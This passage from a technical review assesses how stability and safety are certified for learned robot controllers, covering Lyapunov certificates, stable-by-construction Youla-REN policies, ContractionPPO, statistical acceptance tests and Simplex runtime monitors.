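This comparison is weak evidence about neural controllers. The test systems are linear, ẋ = Mx, and contain no policy. Zanotta and colleagues built each matrix M to be stable, so they knew the answer beforehand, and computing the eigenvalues of M would confirm it in seconds for 500 variables. The methods also use different Lyapunov functions, so the gap between 2 and 500 variables reflects the choice of function as well as how it is checked.

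The estimate depends more on extrapolation as the number of variables N grows. Near a smooth peak, a function falls off with the square of the distance, so the states whose values are within z of the maximum fill a volume proportional to z^(N/2). Zanotta and colleagues show that ξ is then −2/N. With two variables, ξ is −1 and the end point is one σ above μ. With 500 variables, ξ is −0.004 and the end point is 250σ above μ, but a fit that gave −0.003 would put it 333σ above. Even with a thousand blocks, the typical statistical error in ξ is about 0.02, five times its true size. The bound can still be negative if σ is tiny, which happens when nearly all the searches end at the same height, but the result then depends mainly on whether that height is the true maximum.

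The theorem behind the formula assumes that the rate of change falls off from its maximum with the same power of distance in every direction. This assumption fails even for a linear system with a quadratic V. Halving the distance from the equilibrium divides the rate of change by four, so the value closest to zero lies on the surface of the excluded inner set. From there, the rate falls linearly with distance outwards but quadratically along the surface. The maxima still have a finite upper limit, with ξ = −2/(N + 1), so an extended theorem could cover this case.

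A peak that no search visits is a more serious problem. Suppose V increases only in a pocket one hundredth as wide as the region in each of six variables. The pocket fills 10⁻¹² of the volume, and the searches will find it only if the surrounding slope leads them there. If they miss it, the data may still fit the distribution perfectly. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call their certificate conditional. The 99.99 per cent confidence level in the 500-variable test applies only if the searches sample the region adequately, and a finite run generally can't prove that they do.

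Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, make a more modest claim that needs no assumption about peaks. For systems with random disturbances, they certify a minimum probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region. Their box-based method worked for up to five variables, and their sampling method for at least ten, but sampling shows only that the conditions hold outside a small fraction of the states.

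For a fixed V, if about 9,200 independent random states all satisfy the condition, one can be 99.99 per cent confident that it fails on at most 0.1 per cent of the region's volume. The required number of samples does not depend on how many variables the system has. However, a box that fills 0.1 per cent of a 70-dimensional region can be 91 per cent as wide as the region in every dimension. A trajectory that enters the part of the region where the condition fails may stay there, so the sampling result alone doesn't prove that any particular trajectory converges.

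### Policies that are stable by construction

Another approach is to build the policy so that training can't make it unstable. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang et al., 2025) starts with a base controller that already stabilises the system, then adds a neural network that responds to surprises, meaning the differences between the actual sensor readings and those a model predicts.

A system with one state variable shows why this helps. Let the next state be x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where w is an unknown disturbance. Without control, the state grows by a fifth at each step. The base controller u = −0.7x changes this to x⁺ = 0.5x + w. If the controller can measure x exactly, the surprise at each step is simply the previous disturbance. Adding q times the surprise to the action gives

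x⁺ = 0.5x + w + q × (previous w).

The extra term depends on the disturbances but not on the state, so it can't create a feedback loop, however large q is. Once the disturbances stop, the state soon halves at every step. By contrast, a network that received x itself and added 0.6x to the action would make the next state 1.1x + w, and the system would be unstable.

The added network can have memory as long as it is stable on its own. Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), whose formula guarantees stability for any parameter values, so reinforcement learning can change them freely. They call the whole policy a Youla-REN, after Youla's description of all the controllers that stabilise a linear system.

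The guarantee has four conditions:

- With the base controller, the system is contracting, and small changes in its inputs have limited effects.
- The observer, which estimates the state from the sensors, has the same two properties.
- If the initial estimate is correct and there are no disturbances, the observer reproduces the system exactly.
- The equations of the system and the controller are piecewise differentiable, and their outputs change at a limited rate.

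Most of the difficulty is in the first condition. For a nonlinear system, someone still has to prove that the base controller works, and that proof has to cover all the state variables. The base controller can be much simpler than a neural policy, which may make the proof easier but doesn't reduce the number of variables. The condition also applies to every starting state, so an unstable machine with a limited motor can't meet it. In the example, if u must stay between −1 and 1, the state grows from every start above 5, whatever the controller does.

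The condition on the observer requires an accurate model. Suppose the real system in the example is x⁺ = 1.3x + u, but the model uses 1.2x in place of 1.3x. The surprise then contains a tenth of the previous state, so the added network becomes part of a feedback loop. Without disturbances, the next state is 0.6 times the current state plus 0.1q times the previous one. The system is unstable if q is greater than 4.

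Barbara and colleagues deal with model errors by limiting how strongly the network can respond. They tested this on a linearised cart-pole with a pole mass from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. Their policy was stable in tests across that range and performed about as well as the best fixed linear controller that knew the mass. They also trained an LSTM that received the sensor readings directly and added its output to the base controller's action. That policy seemed to work over the training period but became unstable with light poles in longer tests.

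The guarantee is weaker when a nonlinear system has both incomplete sensor information and unknown disturbances. Barbara and colleagues construct an example in which two trajectories under the same constant disturbance never converge, even though all four conditions hold. They prove that the distance between such trajectories shrinks to a limit proportional to the size of the disturbance, so the trajectories converge when there is no disturbance.

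The construction also restricts which policies can be learned. Barbara and colleagues prove that for linear systems, and for nonlinear systems with exact state measurements, it can represent every policy that makes the closed loop contracting and limits its sensitivity to inputs. It excludes policies without these properties, even useful ones. For example, a policy that sends a robot to the nearer of two charging stations is not contracting, because trajectories that end at different stations stay apart. A large REN can also be slow because it must solve an equation at every time step, and the convolutional layers common in image processing are difficult to add to it.

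The experiments involve systems with two to four state variables. In one experiment, the cost function depended only on control effort, so doing nothing minimized it but left the system unstable. Training reduced the effort while keeping the system stable. An ordinary reward would have needed an extra term to discourage the unstable solution.

### What ContractionPPO proves and what it samples

Four-legged robots generally lack a base controller with the proof that a Youla-REN needs. ContractionPPO, which Zinage and colleagues used to train a robot to hold a handstand, instead adds a penalty for violations of a contraction condition to ordinary reinforcement learning. Its certificate combines properties of very different strength:

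| Property | Basis |
|---|---|
| The learned distance measure is never negative | Built into its formula |
| The networks' outputs change at a limited rate | Enforced by scaling the weights |
| The distance measure stays within fixed limits | Penalty at sampled states |
| Distances shrink at the required rate | Penalty at sampled states |
| The physics is smooth and changes at a limited rate | Assumption |
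| The robot stays within the states covered in training | Assumption |

The theorem that is supposed to extend these properties to every state covered in training gives the required contraction rate α the wrong sign, as described earlier. Correcting the sign doesn't fix the theorem, because its condition then requires a sum of nonnegative numbers plus α to be negative, which is impossible. This happens because the proof uses only the size of each effect, so it treats a force that pulls two trajectories together the same as one that pushes them apart. A valid proof would also have to account for the direction of each effect.

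The training penalty also differs from contraction in the usual sense, which concerns two trajectories of the same closed loop. The penalty measures the distance between the robot's state and a target whose joint angles come from the policy's own output. The robot may be physically unable to follow these targets, and then they do not form a trajectory of the closed loop.

Zinage and colleagues also bound the effect of disturbances. If contraction did hold at rate α, a disturbance of size d would leave a long-run error of at most (d/α)√χ, where χ is the ratio between the largest and smallest scaling in the distance measure. They don't give values for these constants, so the formula doesn't provide a limit in metres for the real robot.

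The learned distance measure still seems to help training. When Zinage and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary distance, the robot failed in all 2,500 simulated episodes. They also used the method to stabilise a Booster T1 humanoid on a moving platform.

### Training and testing without a certificate

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) also train for stability, but they don't claim a proof. They run a trained policy for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states and choose the run with the highest reward as a reference. Then they continue training with a new reward for following that run. At each step, the program finds the reference observation closest to the robot's current one and uses the one after it as the target. The reward is 1 if the robot reaches the target and falls to 0.15 at a distance of 1.

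One measure of stability is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The trajectories approach each other if the exponent is negative and diverge if it is positive. For a simulated walking humanoid trained with the SAC algorithm, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.0034, so small differences between trajectories take about 56 times as long to double.

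Young and Pugeault tested six tasks with two training algorithms, and all twelve exponents remained positive after the extra training. The method slowed the divergence but did not produce convergence. The improvement was much smaller with one of the algorithms, PPO. For one walking task, the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053.

A lower exponent doesn't necessarily mean a better policy, since a robot lying still on the floor would have a low exponent too. With PPO, the humanoid policies scored less than 84 out of 1,000 points before the extra training and less than 14 afterwards, although their exponents fell.

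Failure rates measure more directly whether a policy does its job. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies that a customer can run but can't inspect. An episode counts as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. The test runs 10,000 independent episodes and calculates an upper bound on the true failure probability, using a method valid for any sample size. A policy passes if the bound is at most 5 per cent, at an overall confidence level of 90 per cent.

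Only two of the twelve policies passed, even without added noise. One policy for a simulated four-legged robot missed its goal in 1.5 per cent of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8 per cent, so testing task performance alone would not have revealed the problem. A policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6 per cent of episodes, but it did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 per cent. With one noise setting, the bound would have been about 4.9 per cent, but the team tested nine and made each bound stricter to keep the overall confidence at 90 per cent.

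The number of episodes needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables. The test requires no Lyapunov function or equations of motion, so it can include contact, cameras and large networks. But very low failure rates take many episodes to establish. Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million episodes, with 90 per cent confidence, takes about 2.3 million episodes without a failure.

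The result also applies only to the tested distribution of starting states and disturbances. One of the two policies that passed the test failed in 2.9 per cent of episodes without noise. Adding noise to its actions, at 10 per cent of their range, barely changed this rate (3.0 per cent), but adding the same level of noise to its sensor readings as well raised it to 68 per cent. Passing the test also does not establish stability, since a slow divergence may not cause a failure before the episode ends. The LSTM policy that Barbara and colleagues trained for the cart-pole became unstable in this way.

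### Switching to a certified controller

An engineer can also leave the learned policy unverified and monitor it while the machine runs. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches between a high-performance controller without a guarantee and a simpler, safe controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally intended for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems.

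*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) uses this architecture for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The learned controller can drive as long as the certified controller can provably recover from the current state. If the certified region is small, the monitor has to intervene early, so the team enlarges the region in two stages. They first prove contraction in a core region. Then they calculate where the certified controller takes sets of starting states, and add each set that provably reaches the core.

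Most of the monitor's computation is done before the robot runs. Each decision then takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, less than a tenth of the time between control actions. The proof involves only two state variables, the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. A humanoid would need a certified controller for about 70 variables, so switching to one would still require a stability proof in many dimensions.

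The fallback controller's proof may also have gaps. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an LQR controller takes over when a prediction for the next step exceeds a threshold. The proof that the LQR controller's Lyapunov function decreases holds only for a linearised model and only while the motors are below their limits.

Even when the fallback controller has a complete proof, staying in its certified region doesn't guarantee convergence. Take the system x⁺ = x + 0.1u with the fallback u = −x and a certified region from −1 to 1. Suppose the learned policy always outputs u = 5, which adds 0.5 to the state, and the monitor allows this whenever the next state stays in the region. From 0, the state rises to 0.5 and then 1. The fallback takes seven steps to bring it down to 0.48, and the learned policy then pushes it back up to 0.98. This pattern continues, so the state stays in the region without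 converging to 0.

A stricter monitor could guarantee convergence by accepting a learned action only if it reduces V by the required factor and keeps the next state in the region. Otherwise, the certified controller acts. This replaces the proof over boxes with a quick calculation at each step, but it requires the exact state and an accurate model. It also blocks any useful manoeuvre that temporarily raises V.

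None of these rules helps if the machine starts outside the certified region. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, may need a learned policy to swing it up before a certified controller can hold it upright. The learned policy might bring the pendulum upright too fast on every swing, so that its angle is within the core but its velocity is not. Or the pendulum might settle into a regular swing that never gets high enough.

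The method of Jäger and colleagues can't rule this out, because it enlarges the region by following the certified controller, not the learned one. Proving that the learned policy reaches the core would require analyzing it over the much larger region outside the core. One option is to calculate where the policy takes whole sets of states, but the program has to enclose each curved set in a simpler shape. The extra states in that shape carry over to the next step, so the errors accumulate.

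Without such a proof, engineers can test how often the learned policy reaches the core. If it succeeds in all of 10,000 independent trials, they can be 90 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.023 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Once the state enters the core, the certified controller's proof applies.
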